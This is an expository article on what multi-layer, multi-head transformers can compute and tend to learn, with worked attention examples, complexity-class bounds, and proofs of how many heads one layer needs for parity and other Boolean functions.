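# What multi-layer, multi-head transformers can represent and tend to learn, and when single-head or single-layer results mislead

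## Transformers, expressivity and inductive bias

A transformer is a neural network that represents each symbol of an input sequence as a vector and updates those vectors in a stack of layers. In every layer, attention lets each position take in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The design dates from 2017 and underlies today's large language models. Theorists have studied which functions a transformer can compute and which functions training tends to produce.

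Most theorems about transformers concern models smaller than the ones people train. A proof may assume a single layer, a single attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel within a layer), or no feed-forward network. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer, however many heads it has, can compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, at every input length. The paper also constructs a four-layer transformer that can, so the one-layer limit does not apply to transformers in general. Similarly, a proof that training drives a single head toward one kind of solution does not establish what training does to eight heads in six layers.

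### One layer in full

The input is a string of $n$ tokens: words, pieces of words or, in much of the theory, bits. An embedding table assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers, and $x_i$ denotes the vector at position $i$. A layer with $H$ heads computes

$$\alpha^h_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q^h_i \cdot k^h_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q^h_i \cdot k^h_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad q^h_i = W_Q^h x_i, \quad k^h_j = W_K^h x_j$$

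$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, W_V^h x_j$$

$$z_i = y_i + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 y_i + b_1) + b_2$$

Head $h$ has four matrices of its own. $W_Q^h$ turns the vector at position $i$ into a query, $W_K^h$ turns the vector at position $j$ into a key, and the dot product of query and key is a score. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with that length. The softmax, which is the fraction in the first line, turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, so $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the share of head $h$'s attention at position $i$ that goes to position $j$. $W_V^h$ produces the value vectors that the head averages with these shares, and the output projection $W_O^h$ maps the average back to $d$ numbers. The query and key matrices (the QK weights) determine where a head attends, and the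 value and output matrices (the OV weights) determine what it copies from there.

The layer adds together the outputs of its heads. The original transformer joined them end to end and multiplied the result by one large matrix, which is the same computation, as Strobl, Merrill and colleagues point out in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023). The $x_i$ at the start of the second line is the residual connection, which means that a layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The third line is the feed-forward block, with matrices $W_1, W_2$ and vectors $b_1, b_2$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Transformers used in practice also apply layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. The equations above omit it, as many proofs do.

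Suppose one head reads the three-token input 1 0 1. The token 0 has the vector (1, 0, 0) and the token 1 has the vector (0, 1, 0), which leaves the third slot empty for the head's output. $W_Q$ makes every query equal to 1, $W_K$ gives the token 1 the key $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and the token 0 the key 0, and $W_V$ gives them the values +1 and −1 respectively. Since $d_k = 1$, dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ leaves the scores unchanged. At position 3 the scores are 1.10, 0 and 1.10. Their exponentials are 3, 1 and 3, which sum to 7, so the attention weights are 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. The weighted average of the values is 3/7 − 1/7 + 3/7 = 5/7, about 0.71. If $W_O$ writes that number into the third slot, the residual connection leaves position 3 with the vector (0, 1, 0.71).

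Across the eight three-bit strings, the same head gives the third slot the value −1 for 000, 1/5 for any string with a single 1, 5/7 for two ones and 1 for three. A feed-forward block that reads the slot as $t$ and computes $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 1/5)$ maps these values to 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is logical OR. Changing only the QK weights, so that the query is zero, turns OR into a majority vote. All three attention weights become 1/3, the head outputs the number of ones minus the number of zeros, divided by three, and the same feed-forward block returns 1 exactly when the ones outnumber the zeros.

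### Masks, positions and stacking

The sums above run only over positions $j \le i$. This restriction is called causal masking. A language model predicts the next token from the earlier ones, so no position may attend to later ones. In the example, position 2 attends only to the bits 1 and 0, with weights 3/4 and 1/4, and outputs 1/2. Without the mask it would output 5/7, like position 3. The mask makes no difference to a one-layer model that gives its answer at the last position, because that position attends to the whole string either way. It does make a difference in deeper models. For example, a three-layer construction for parity that Kozachinskiy and Steifer published in 2025 works only without the mask.

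The example head also returns 5/7 for 0 1 1 and for 1 1 0, because a weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms. A transformer therefore adds to each $x_i$ a positional encoding, a vector that depends on $i$. The original design used sines and cosines of different frequencies. Theorists often prefer simpler quantities such as $i$, $1/i$ or $i/n$. The choice matters because $i/n$ depends on the length of the whole input, which is not available at most positions under a causal mask. The mask itself supplies some positional information. If every string begins with a special start token, a head that attends equally to all visible positions can compute $1/i$ at position $i$ (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025, *The Transformer Cookbook*).

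Each layer takes the previous layer's outputs $z_i$ as its inputs $x_i$. In hand-built constructions, each layer usually writes only into empty slots, so the network resembles, as Yang and colleagues put it, a program in which every layer sets some new variables and can read all the earlier ones. Depth matters for attention because it changes what a key can contain. In the first layer, the key at position $j$ depends only on token $j$ and its position, while in the second layer it can depend on everything up to position $j$.

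### Parity, majority and induction

Much of the theory uses a few small tasks. Parity returns 1 if the input contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, though some definitions swap the two outputs, which is equivalent for most purposes. Majority returns 1 if more than half of the bits are ones. Both depend only on the number of ones, but flipping a single bit always changes parity, while it changes majority only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. One head with equal attention weights computes majority at every length, by the averaging shown above.

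In the one-hop induction task, which depends on token order, the model must find the last earlier occurrence of the final token and output the token that followed it. In the string baebcabebdea, an example from *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), the final token is a, the previous a is in sixth place, and b follows it, so the answer is b. The task has drawn so much attention because transformers trained on ordinary next-token prediction develop heads that do this. Two layers can solve it. The first copies each token's identity one place to the right, and the second searches for the match. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger.

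### Representing a function and finding it

A model's expressivity is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights. A function is learnable if training on a finite amount of data finds weights that compute it. Inductive bias is the tendency of a model and its training method to favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

Suppose the training data are four three-bit strings with their answers: 000 gives 0, and 100, 010 and 001 each give 1. Sixteen functions fit these data, because the data don't determine the answers for the other four strings. Parity and OR both fit, but they disagree on 110, 101 and 011.

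Whether a transformer can represent parity depends on its architecture. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that parity of $k$ bits takes exactly $k$ heads in a one-layer model without feed-forward blocks, where a fixed query token ends the string. A one-head model of this kind therefore cannot compute three-bit parity, however much data it is trained on, but a three-head model can. If training the three-head model on the four strings still produces OR, its inductive bias favored OR over parity. OR does not fit all eight strings, but training on all eight may still fail to reach parity, even though weights that compute it exist.

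(This theorem is consistent with the impossibility result of Kozachinskiy and colleagues. Three heads suffice for three bits and a hundred for a hundred bits, but a model with a fixed number of heads runs out once the strings get long enough.)

The same thing happens at a more realistic size. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, trained transformers with two to six layers and one to eight heads on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. Every model trained on majority learned it perfectly, while the models trained on parity did not learn it. The training data covered a tiny fraction of the $2^{100}$ possible strings, so the models had to generalize to almost every input, and models from the same range of sizes did so correctly for majority but not for parity. This difference is hard to attribute to a shortage of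 data, since both functions had the same amount. It does not quite prove that each of these models could represent parity, because many published constructions for parity rely on special design choices. Kozachinskiy and colleagues list several, including hard attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions, and positional encodings that depend on the input's length.

One explanation for why training misses parity is that the training error oscillates sharply near some of the most important weights, so small weight updates get little guidance. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) adopts this explanation from earlier work.

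Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability, because if no weights compute a function, no training method will find them, at least for the models and input lengths that the proof covers. A construction shows that the right weights exist, but not that training will find them. A failed training run is only weak evidence that the right weights do not exist, since a better optimiser might find them.

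A strong inductive bias is not a defect in itself. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with plain feed-forward networks on noisy parity-type data and finds that transformers' strong bias toward simple functions helps them on noisy data but hurts them on very complex features when an easier shortcut is available.

### The reduced models

Five simplifications account for most of the smaller models in the literature, often in combination.

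The first is to allow only one head per layer, which leaves a single attention pattern to track in each. Yang and colleagues define their transformers this way because $H$ consecutive single-head layers can replace one layer with $H$ heads. This substitution is reasonable when the number of layers is unrestricted, but it isn't available when a theorem fixes that number. Trained networks sometimes spread one computation over several heads. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) cites a model in which parity could barely be read from the output of any one head but could be read almost perfectly from all of them together.

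Restricting the model to one layer makes exact impossibility proofs possible. Each first-layer key depends on a single token, so a head's output at the last position is a ratio of two sums whose terms each involve only one earlier token, which can be analyzed with ordinary algebra. Proving that a function needs more than some larger number of layers is much harder. Rajaraman and colleagues also justify the restriction as a way to separate the contribution of heads from that of depth and feed-forward computation.

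Attention-only models omit the feed-forward blocks. A feed-forward block with $2^m$ hidden units can compute any Boolean function of $m$ bits stored at its position, so including it makes it hard to tell what attention contributes. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a model with two attention-only layers of one head each, on the grounds that feed-forward blocks are neither necessary nor useful for its task, which seems reasonable for that task. But the mechanism behind induction becomes more complex in larger models with more layers and with feed-forward blocks, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

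Linear attention removes the softmax, so a head outputs $\sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$, where $v_j = W_V x_j$. Without the softmax's exponentials and division, the output is a polynomial in the model's parameters, which makes the gradients much easier to write out and follow during training. The attention weights no longer need to be positive or sum to one, so the head need not compute an average. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares linear and softmax attention on the same one-layer copying task to isolate how the softmax affects the way copying emerges.

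The last simplification fixes the QK weights and trains only the rest. Theorists may set the query and key matrices to zero, which gives every visible position equal weight, or leave them at their random starting values, which is known as frozen-QK. In a one-layer model the attention weights are then constants for any given input, and a head's output is linear in the product $W_O W_V$. Without feed-forward blocks, training comes close to linear regression, which is very well understood. But the head cannot learn where to attend. In the three-bit example, a head whose query stays at zero can only average the values, and training can change only those values.

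## Reading the assumptions of a theorem

Two theorems about transformers can both be true even if they seem to contradict each other, because each applies only to the model defined in its paper. Strobl and colleagues list ten ways in which the transformers in theoretical papers differ, from the positional encoding to the rule for accepting a string, and any of them can change a result. It helps to check the assumptions in a fixed order: the kind of attention, the numerical precision, the attention mask, which resources are unbounded, whether one set of weights serves every length, whether the answer must be exact, whether the theorem concerns existence or learning, how many forward passes the model gets, and whether the proof depends on a conjecture.

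The direction of the theorem matters at every step. An upper bound on expressivity limits what a class of models can compute, while a construction exhibits something the class can compute. Generous assumptions, such as unlimited precision, strengthen an upper bound, because a real model with less cannot do better. They weaken a construction, because the real model may lack what the construction uses. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Many papers call an impossibility result a "lower bound", meaning a lower bound on the layers, heads or time that a task needs.)

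### Kind of attention

The example head from the previous section, with its query set to zero, computes majority by averaging values of +1 for ones and −1 for zeros. On the string 1 0 0 it outputs −1/3, which is correct because the zeros outnumber the ones. Replacing the softmax while keeping the same parameters can change the answer. Unique hard attention reads only the highest-scoring position. All three scores are equal here, so if ties break toward the left, the head outputs +1, the value of the first bit, which is wrong. Average-hard attention splits the weight equally among tied positions and gives −1/3 again.

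No choice of weights lets a bidirectional transformer with unique hard attention compute majority, whatever its fixed number of layers and heads. Hao, Angluin and Frank proved in 2022 that AC0 circuits can simulate every such transformer. These circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, with constant depth, a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length, and any number of inputs per gate. Circuit theorists proved in the 1980s that they cannot compute majority.

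With a causal mask the limit is tighter. Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved that masked transformers with unique hard attention and no positional encodings recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the sets of strings that can be defined, without counting, by statements about which symbols occur and in what order, such as "every 1 comes before every 0". Majority is not star-free, because a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise any star-free language but cannot track how far the ones are ahead of the zeros when that lead can grow without limit.

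Softmax attention with logarithmic precision, where the number of bits per stored number grows like the logarithm of the input length, lies in a larger class, TC0. This is AC0 plus gates that output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. One such gate computes majority, so the TC0 bound does not rule majority out. The averaging head, not this bound, shows that a transformer can compute majority.

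| Model | Class | Kind of result | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard attention, masked, no positional encodings | star-free | exact | impossible |
| Unique hard attention, bidirectional | AC0 | upper bound | impossible |
| Softmax attention, constant precision, every operation rounded | AC0 | upper bound | impossible |
| Softmax attention, logarithmic precision | TC0 | upper bound | possible, by construction |

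*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) sorts the known results in this way, and the third column matters as much as the second. A task can be in AC0 even if no transformer with unique hard attention can do it. In approximate majority, a model must accept strings with at least two-thirds ones and reject those with at most one-third, and may give either answer in between. AC0 circuits can do this, but Barceló and colleagues proved in 2024 that no bidirectional transformer with unique hard attention can. The TC0 bound is probably loose too, though for logarithmic precision that is still a conjecture.

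A hardness result that assumes unique hard attention is very weak evidence about how real transformers handle tasks that require counting or averaging, because real transformers use softmax, and small ones learn majority when Altabaa and colleagues train them.

### Precision

The averaging head needs precision that grows with the input length. On a string of $n$ bits with one more 1 than 0s, it outputs $1/n$. Distinguishing $1/n$ from zero in fixed-point arithmetic takes about $\log_2 n$ bits of precision, or about 20 bits for a million tokens.

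Where the rounding happens also matters. Suppose a number format keeps eight significant bits and the model rounds after every addition. A running count of ones then stops at 256, because 257 needs a ninth bit. London and Kanade proved in 2025 that a constant-precision softmax transformer that rounds every operation is again limited to AC0, so it cannot compute majority. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang have a constant-precision construction that covers majority, but their model, which could also be called a "fixed-precision softmax transformer", rounds everything except the sums inside attention.

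Unlimited precision causes the opposite trouble. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, uses palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, as the example. Let the attention weights of a single softmax head shrink tenfold with each step from either end of the string toward the middle, and let ones count positively in the left half and negatively in the right half. The head's output is then proportional to

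$$(a_1 - b_1) + \tfrac{1}{10}(a_2 - b_2) + \tfrac{1}{100}(a_3 - b_3) + \dots$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th bit from the left and $b_i$ the $i$-th from the right. The string 0110 gives 0, and 0010 gives −0.1. The sum is zero only for palindromes, so one layer of constant width recognises them at every length. The trick hides the whole string in the digits of one number, and it needs a number of bits proportional to $n$. If the precision grows more slowly than every power of $n$, one layer needs a width that does grow as a power of $n$.

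Some impossibility results still hold after the change. Kozachinskiy proves that a one-layer softmax transformer, even with infinite precision, cannot look up an entry in a list and then use it as the address of a second lookup unless the width or the feed-forward block grows as a power of $n$. The same is true of deciding whether two numbers in a list sum to zero. The proof has to limit the size of the feed-forward block, because an infinitely precise head can encode the entire input in one number, and a large enough block can then compute any function of it.

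### Masks

A causal mask can make an easy task impossible. One bidirectional layer can output the majority of a whole bit string at every position, but a causally masked model of any size fails at position 1, where its output can depend only on the first bit.

Masks also interact with positional encodings, so the two assumptions are best read together. The star-free result assumes that the mask is the only source of positional information and that it is strict, meaning a position cannot attend even to itself. The ordinary causal mask gives a weaker model. Adding sinusoidal encodings lets the model recognise the strings of even length, which do not form a star-free language, but no positional encoding lets it recognise majority.

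The mask affects what researchers can currently prove about softmax attention with several layers. Kozachinskiy recounts that bidirectional transformers with a constant number of layers can simulate a family of circuits, and that proving limits on what those circuits can compute seems to require a breakthrough in complexity theory. Chen, Peng and Wu avoided this barrier in 2024 by considering only causally masked models, so their result does not automatically apply to bidirectional ones.

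### Unbounded resources

Of the resources a theorem may let grow with input length, width makes its conclusions least informative. Suppose that the input has $N$ bits and the vector at each position has at least $N$ slots. Let the value vector for position $i$ have bit $i$ in slot $i$ and zeros elsewhere. One head with equal attention weights then gives the last position every bit, each divided by $N$. For the string 1 0 1, the slots contain 1/3, 0 and 1/3. If the feed-forward block at that position is wide enough, it can compute any Boolean function of the input, so one layer and one head suffice for every such function at that length, including parity and majority. Attention only collects the input at one position, so a claim that depth doesn't matter is uninformative if the theorem allows this construction.

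A theorem in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* comes close to this edge. It concerns Massively Parallel Computation, a model in which many machines with small memories work in rounds and exchange messages after each one. A transformer with $R + 1$ layers can simulate $R$ rounds, but if each machine holds $N^{\delta}$ words, the transformer's width grows like $N^{4\delta} \log N$. At $\delta = 0.1$, the width stays far below $N$ for long inputs. When $\delta$ is $1/4$ or more, the width exceeds $N$ and, according to a footnote, the construction becomes trivial.

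The same paper lets the feed-forward blocks and the query, key and value maps be arbitrary functions, which may differ from position to position. This makes its positive results hard to transfer to real models but its negative results more convincing, since a task that a transformer cannot solve with unlimited local computation is also one it cannot solve with less.

### One set of weights for every length

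"For every $n$ there is a transformer that computes $f$ on inputs of length $n$" is a much weaker statement than "there is a transformer that computes $f$". Rajaraman and colleagues' head count for parity is of the weaker type.

A result that allows a different network for each input length can be very weak. In an extreme case, it covers a problem no algorithm can solve, which is deciding for every $n$ whether the $n$-th computer program in some fixed list ever halts. If $n$ is encoded as a string of $n$ ones, each input length has a single yes-or-no answer, and a circuit that outputs that constant is correct. A family of tiny circuits, one per length, therefore "solves" the problem, and transformers with a separate bias for each length could do the same.

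Strobl and colleagues rank the ways a transformer can depend on the input length $n$. A positional encoding such as $i/n$ is the mildest. Weights that change with $n$ are a stronger dependence, since a user would have to train a new model for each maximum length, and a number of parameters that grows with $n$ is stronger still. Results in which one fixed set of weights works at every length are called parameter-uniform. Allowing dependence on length makes an impossibility result stronger. For example, the AC0 bound for hard attention rules out majority even though it allows a different circuit at every length.

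### Exact or approximate answers

The feed-forward block in the previous section turned the averaging head's output $t$ into $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 1/5)$. For three bits, this is exactly 1 whenever most of the bits are ones. For 1,001 bits with 501 ones, $t$ is 1/1001 and the block returns about 0.005. The model therefore computes majority at every length if any positive output counts as "yes", but if the theorem requires a fixed margin between yes and no, it fails on long strings with nearly equal numbers of ones and zeros.

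Different assumptions also explain two results on parity that seem to conflict. Hahn proved in 2020 that softmax transformers cannot generate parity strings, and Chiang and Cholak built softmax transformers in 2022 that recognise them. Strobl and colleagues explain how both results hold. Hahn's proof requires that a change in the input to any position-wise function produce at most a proportional change in its output, and that the error in the predicted probabilities approach zero as strings get longer. One of Chiang and Cholak's constructions meets the first condition but gives the correct answer a probability only slightly above one half. Another can bring that probability as close to one as desired, but it breaks the first condition by using layer normalisation without the small constant that implementations add to the variance.

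The majority task shows why the constant added to the variance in layer normalisation matters. Without it, normalising the pair $(t, -t)$ gives $(1, -1)$ for every positive $t$, however small. With a constant of 0.00001, $t = 1/1001$ becomes only about 0.30, and the result gets closer to zero as strings get longer.

### Existence, learning and the number of passes

A construction for parity exists, but the trained models in the previous section did not learn it. An upper bound such as TC0 gives even less reason to expect success, because it does not supply a construction. Theorems about learning need the same scrutiny. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that a learner can generalise to longer inputs on a certain family of tasks, but their learner picks the least complex transformer that fits *all* inputs up to some length, which is a different procedure from gradient descent on a sample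 of inputs.

Nearly all the limits above apply to a single forward pass. A model that writes intermediate tokens and reads them back can compute far more. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers with logarithmic precision and a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve exactly the yes/no problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Parity becomes easy because the model can write the running parity after each bit (for 1 0 1 it writes 1, 1, 0), and each step needs only the last bit written and one bit of the input. So a proof that a transformer cannot compute something in one pass does not apply to a model that reasons at length before it answers.

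However, the model may need many extra steps. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* proves that a one-layer transformer that repeats the induction lookup $k$ times needs either at least $k$ intermediate tokens or, when $k$ is small, a size that grows almost in proportion to the input.

### Conjectures

The claims so far about majority, Kozachinskiy's one-layer results, and the bound on intermediate tokens are all unconditional, but many of the claims about harder tasks rest on an unproved assumption.

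The most common assumption is that TC0 differs from NC1. NC1 contains the problems that circuits with two-input gates solve in depth proportional to $\log n$. It includes all of TC0, and most complexity theorists believe that it is larger. One problem in NC1 is to decide whether a sequence of rearrangements of five objects returns every object to its original place. A machine with 120 states, one for each ordering, solves it easily. The problem is also among the hardest in NC1, so if TC0 differs from NC1, no softmax transformer with constant depth and logarithmic precision can solve it at all lengths in one pass. If the two classes are equal, this argument fails, but such transformers still might not be able to solve the problem, because TC0 is only an upper bound on what they can compute.

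Depth results often use another conjecture, about telling one cycle of $N$ nodes from two cycles of $N/2$ nodes. In Massively Parallel Computation with small memories, no known method does this in fewer than about $\log N$ rounds, and the conjecture is that none exists. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* relies on it to show that a transformer of limited size needs depth of order $\log D$ to decide whether a graph is connected, where $D$ bounds the diameter of the graph's connected parts. The paper's matching construction, with depth of order $\log D$, needs no conjecture.

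### After the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis

Other theorems concern the time needed to calculate attention. The direct method compares all $n^2$ pairs of tokens. Alman and Song proved in 2023 that, when the query and key vectors have about $\log n$ entries, whether a much faster algorithm exists depends on the size of those entries. If the entries are well below $\sqrt{\log n}$, an algorithm runs in nearly linear time. They argued that no algorithm is substantially faster than $n^2$ when the entries are about $\sqrt{\log n}$, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH).

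$k$-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for $N$ variables that satisfy a list of clauses with at most $k$ variables each. Trying every assignment takes about $2^N$ steps, and SETH is the hypothesis that no constant $c < 1$ allows $k$-SAT to be solved in $2^{cN}$ steps for every $k$. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 with algorithms that take $2^{O(N \log\log N/\sqrt{\log N})}$ steps for every fixed $k$ (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*). Any theorem that assumed SETH now needs a proof that doesn't rely on it.

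The hardness proofs for fast attention go through an intermediate problem called Orthogonal Vectors. Given two lists of $n$ vectors of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether some vector in one list and some vector in the other have no position where both are 1. To reduce SAT to this problem, split the $N$ variables into halves and list the $2^{N/2}$ assignments of each half. Give every assignment a vector with one entry per clause, 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Two vectors, one from each list, have no shared 1 exactly when the two half-assignments together satisfy every clause. An algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ would therefore solve SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon/2)N}$, so SETH implies that Orthogonal Vectors is hard.

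The implication holds in only one direction, so a fast SAT algorithm does not produce a fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (Chukhin, 2026), written after the refutation, lists the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors as an open conjecture. It also proves this hardness unconditionally for constant-depth AND/OR circuits when the vectors have polylogarithmic length. This is only supporting evidence, because general algorithms are not restricted to such circuits.

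Paper by paper, the refutation has these consequences:

- Alman and Song's 2023 bound, and their 2024 extension to the gradients used in training, lose SETH but still hold if Orthogonal Vectors is hard.
- The same is true of the 2026 bound by Gupta, Huang, Saha, Xu and Ye, which covers vectors whose length grows extremely slowly with $n$.
- Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde also stated their 2023 quadratic bound under SETH, but their reductions start from Orthogonal Vectors, so the bound survives on that weaker assumption.
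- The results on AC0, star-free languages and TC0 never used SETH.

Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, simplify the chain of reductions by showing that a single attention computation finds the largest inner product between each query and a list of keys, with vectors of the same length. The hardness of Orthogonal Vectors then gives a nearly quadratic lower bound for attention whenever the vector length grows with $n$, however slowly.

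Brunner and colleagues propose the Satisfiability Hypothesis as a replacement in other fields, but it does not help here. It rules out SAT algorithms that run in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ on formulas of length $L$, which preserves many exponential-time bounds with a small loss. However, it allows an algorithm that takes $2^{0.99N}$ steps, and a somewhat faster method for Orthogonal Vectors would yield no more than that. A closer substitute is the hypothesis that SAT with clauses of unlimited length still needs about $2^N$ steps, up to a polynomial factor in the number of clauses. The October algorithms handle only fixed clause lengths, so they leave this hypothesis open.

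Even a secure quadratic bound assumes that the vector length grows with $n$. For a fixed length $d$, Huang and Chen give an algorithm whose time grows like $n^{2 - 2/(\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is nearly linear at $d = 2$ or $3$. At $d = 64$, however, the exponent is about 1.94 and the hidden constants depend on $d$, so the theorem does not provide a practical way to speed up language models.

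## How many heads a single layer needs

The head complexity of a function is the smallest number of heads a one-layer attention-only model needs to compute it. Most theoretical results about it date from 2026. In the standard setup, the input is a string of $n$ bits followed by a fixed query token. The heads attend from the query token to the bits, and the model outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the head outputs exceeds a threshold.

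The theorems are about which weights exist, not about training, and they assume softmax attention with unlimited width and precision. The mask makes no difference because the query token comes last. The weights may differ for each input length. The answer must be right on every string, but the margin can be arbitrarily small.

### One head is a weighted vote

Before normalisation, a head gives position $i$ a positive weight that depends on the bit there, say $r_i$ for a 0 and $s_i$ for a 1. Since $x_i$ is 0 or 1, this weight equals $r_i + (s_i - r_i)x_i$. The softmax denominator adds these weights and the query token's own constant weight, so it is a constant plus a weighted sum of the bits, which is called an affine function. The numerator is affine too, because each position contributes its weight times its value and both depend only on the bit at that position. One head therefore adds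 to the score a ratio of two affine functions:

$$\frac{N(x)}{D(x)} = \frac{A_1x_1 + \dots + A_nx_n + b}{C_1x_1 + \dots + C_nx_n + d}, \qquad D(x) > 0$$

The OR head from the opening section gives each 1 a weight of 3 and each 0 a weight of 1, with values +1 and −1. On three bits with $c$ ones, it outputs $(4c - 3)/(2c + 3)$, which is −1, 1/5, 5/7 and 1 for $c = 0, 1, 2, 3$.

A one-head model answers 1 when $N/D$ exceeds some threshold $\tau$. Because $D$ is positive, this is equivalent to $N - \tau D > 0$, and $N - \tau D$ is also affine. So one head can compute only linear threshold functions, which return 1 when a weighted sum of the bits exceeds a threshold. AND, OR and majority are examples. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* also proves the converse, that one head can compute every linear threshold function. A head can output $\theta_0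 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i$ divided by $1 + \sum_i x_i$, and because the divisor is positive, the sign stays the same.

A weighted vote cannot compute XOR, the parity of two bits. Any affine function $L$ satisfies $L(00) + L(11) = L(01) + L(10)$, since each bit equals 1 once on each side. But XOR requires both terms on the right to be positive and neither term on the left to be. *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR?* (Viswanathan, 2026) gives this argument for a single head.

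### Two heads compute XOR

In an easy two-head solution, one head computes OR, the other computes AND, and the model subtracts the second from the first. A different solution is more useful here because it extends to parity of any length.

Let $c$ be the number of ones, and let a positive score mean "even". The score must then be positive at $c = 0$, negative at $c = 1$ and positive at $c = 2$. The polynomial $(c - \tfrac12)(c - \tfrac32)$ has these signs, and dividing it by $(c+1)(c+2)$, which is positive, does not change them. Partial fractions split the quotient into two pieces, each with the denominator of a single head:

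$$\frac{(c - \frac12)(c - \frac32)}{(c+1)(c+2)} = \frac{c + 4.75}{c+1} - \frac{8.75}{c+2}$$

Head 1 gives each 0 a weight of 1/2 and each 1 a weight of 3/2, so its weights add up to $c + 1$ on a two-bit string. Its values are 4.75 for a 0 and 2.25 for a 1. Head 2 gives each 0 a weight of 1 and each 1 a weight of 2, so its weights add up to $c + 2$. Its values are −4.375 for a 0 and −2.1875 for a 1. The query token has almost no effect on either head.

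| String | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 4.750 | −4.375 | +0.375 |
| 01 or 10 | 2.875 | −2.917 | −0.042 |
| 11 | 2.250 | −2.188 | +0.063 |

Rajaraman and colleagues use this recipe to compute $k$-bit parity with $k$ heads for every $k$, but the construction quickly becomes numerically fragile as $k$ grows. For ten bits, several of the ten heads output numbers in the hundreds of thousands, and on a string with seven ones the outputs cancel to about −0.00000003. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so it would lose the answer. Other constructions might do better, but this one shows that a proof that exactly $k$ heads suffice guarantees little about a model that anyone could run.

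### Why $k$ heads cannot compute parity of $k + 1$ bits

The proof by Rajaraman and colleagues is short and needs only school algebra. The score of a $k$-head model is a sum of $k$ ratios $N_j/D_j$, and the threshold can be absorbed into the first numerator. Multiplying the score by all the denominators leaves its sign alone, because they are positive, and gives

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} N_j(x) \prod_{j' \neq j} D_{j'}(x)$$

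This expands into terms that are each a product of $k$ factors, one from each head. Each factor depends on at most one bit, so each term depends on at most $k$ bits. If the input has $k + 1$ bits, every term is therefore independent of at least one of them.

We now sum $F$ over all $2^{k+1}$ strings, with a plus sign if the string has an even number of ones and a minus sign if it has an odd number. Each term in $F$ ignores at least one bit, so we can pair the strings that differ only in that bit. The term has the same value on both strings in a pair, but they carry opposite signs, so the two contributions cancel. The signed total is therefore zero.

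But if the model computed parity, $F$ would be positive on every odd string and never positive on an even one, so the signed total would be strictly negative, a contradiction. With one head and two bits, the argument reduces to the XOR identity above.

The bound holds even with unlimited vector width and weight precision, because the proof doesn't depend on either. It also holds if every combination of token and position has its own arbitrary embedding.

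### Counting heads by threshold degree

For any function, clearing denominators turns a $k$-head model that computes it into a polynomial of degree at most $k$ whose sign gives the answer. The threshold degree of a function is the smallest degree of any polynomial whose sign gives the function's value, so a function of threshold degree $T$ needs at least $T$ heads. Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that $n$-bit parity has threshold degree $n$.

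For symmetric functions, which depend only on the number of ones, the bound is exact. The number of heads required is the number of times the function's answer changes as the number of ones goes from 0 to $n$. Majority changes once and needs one head, while parity changes $n$ times and needs $n$. On nine bits, "the number of ones is divisible by 3" is true at 0, 3, 6 and 9 ones, so the answer changes six times and the function needs six heads.

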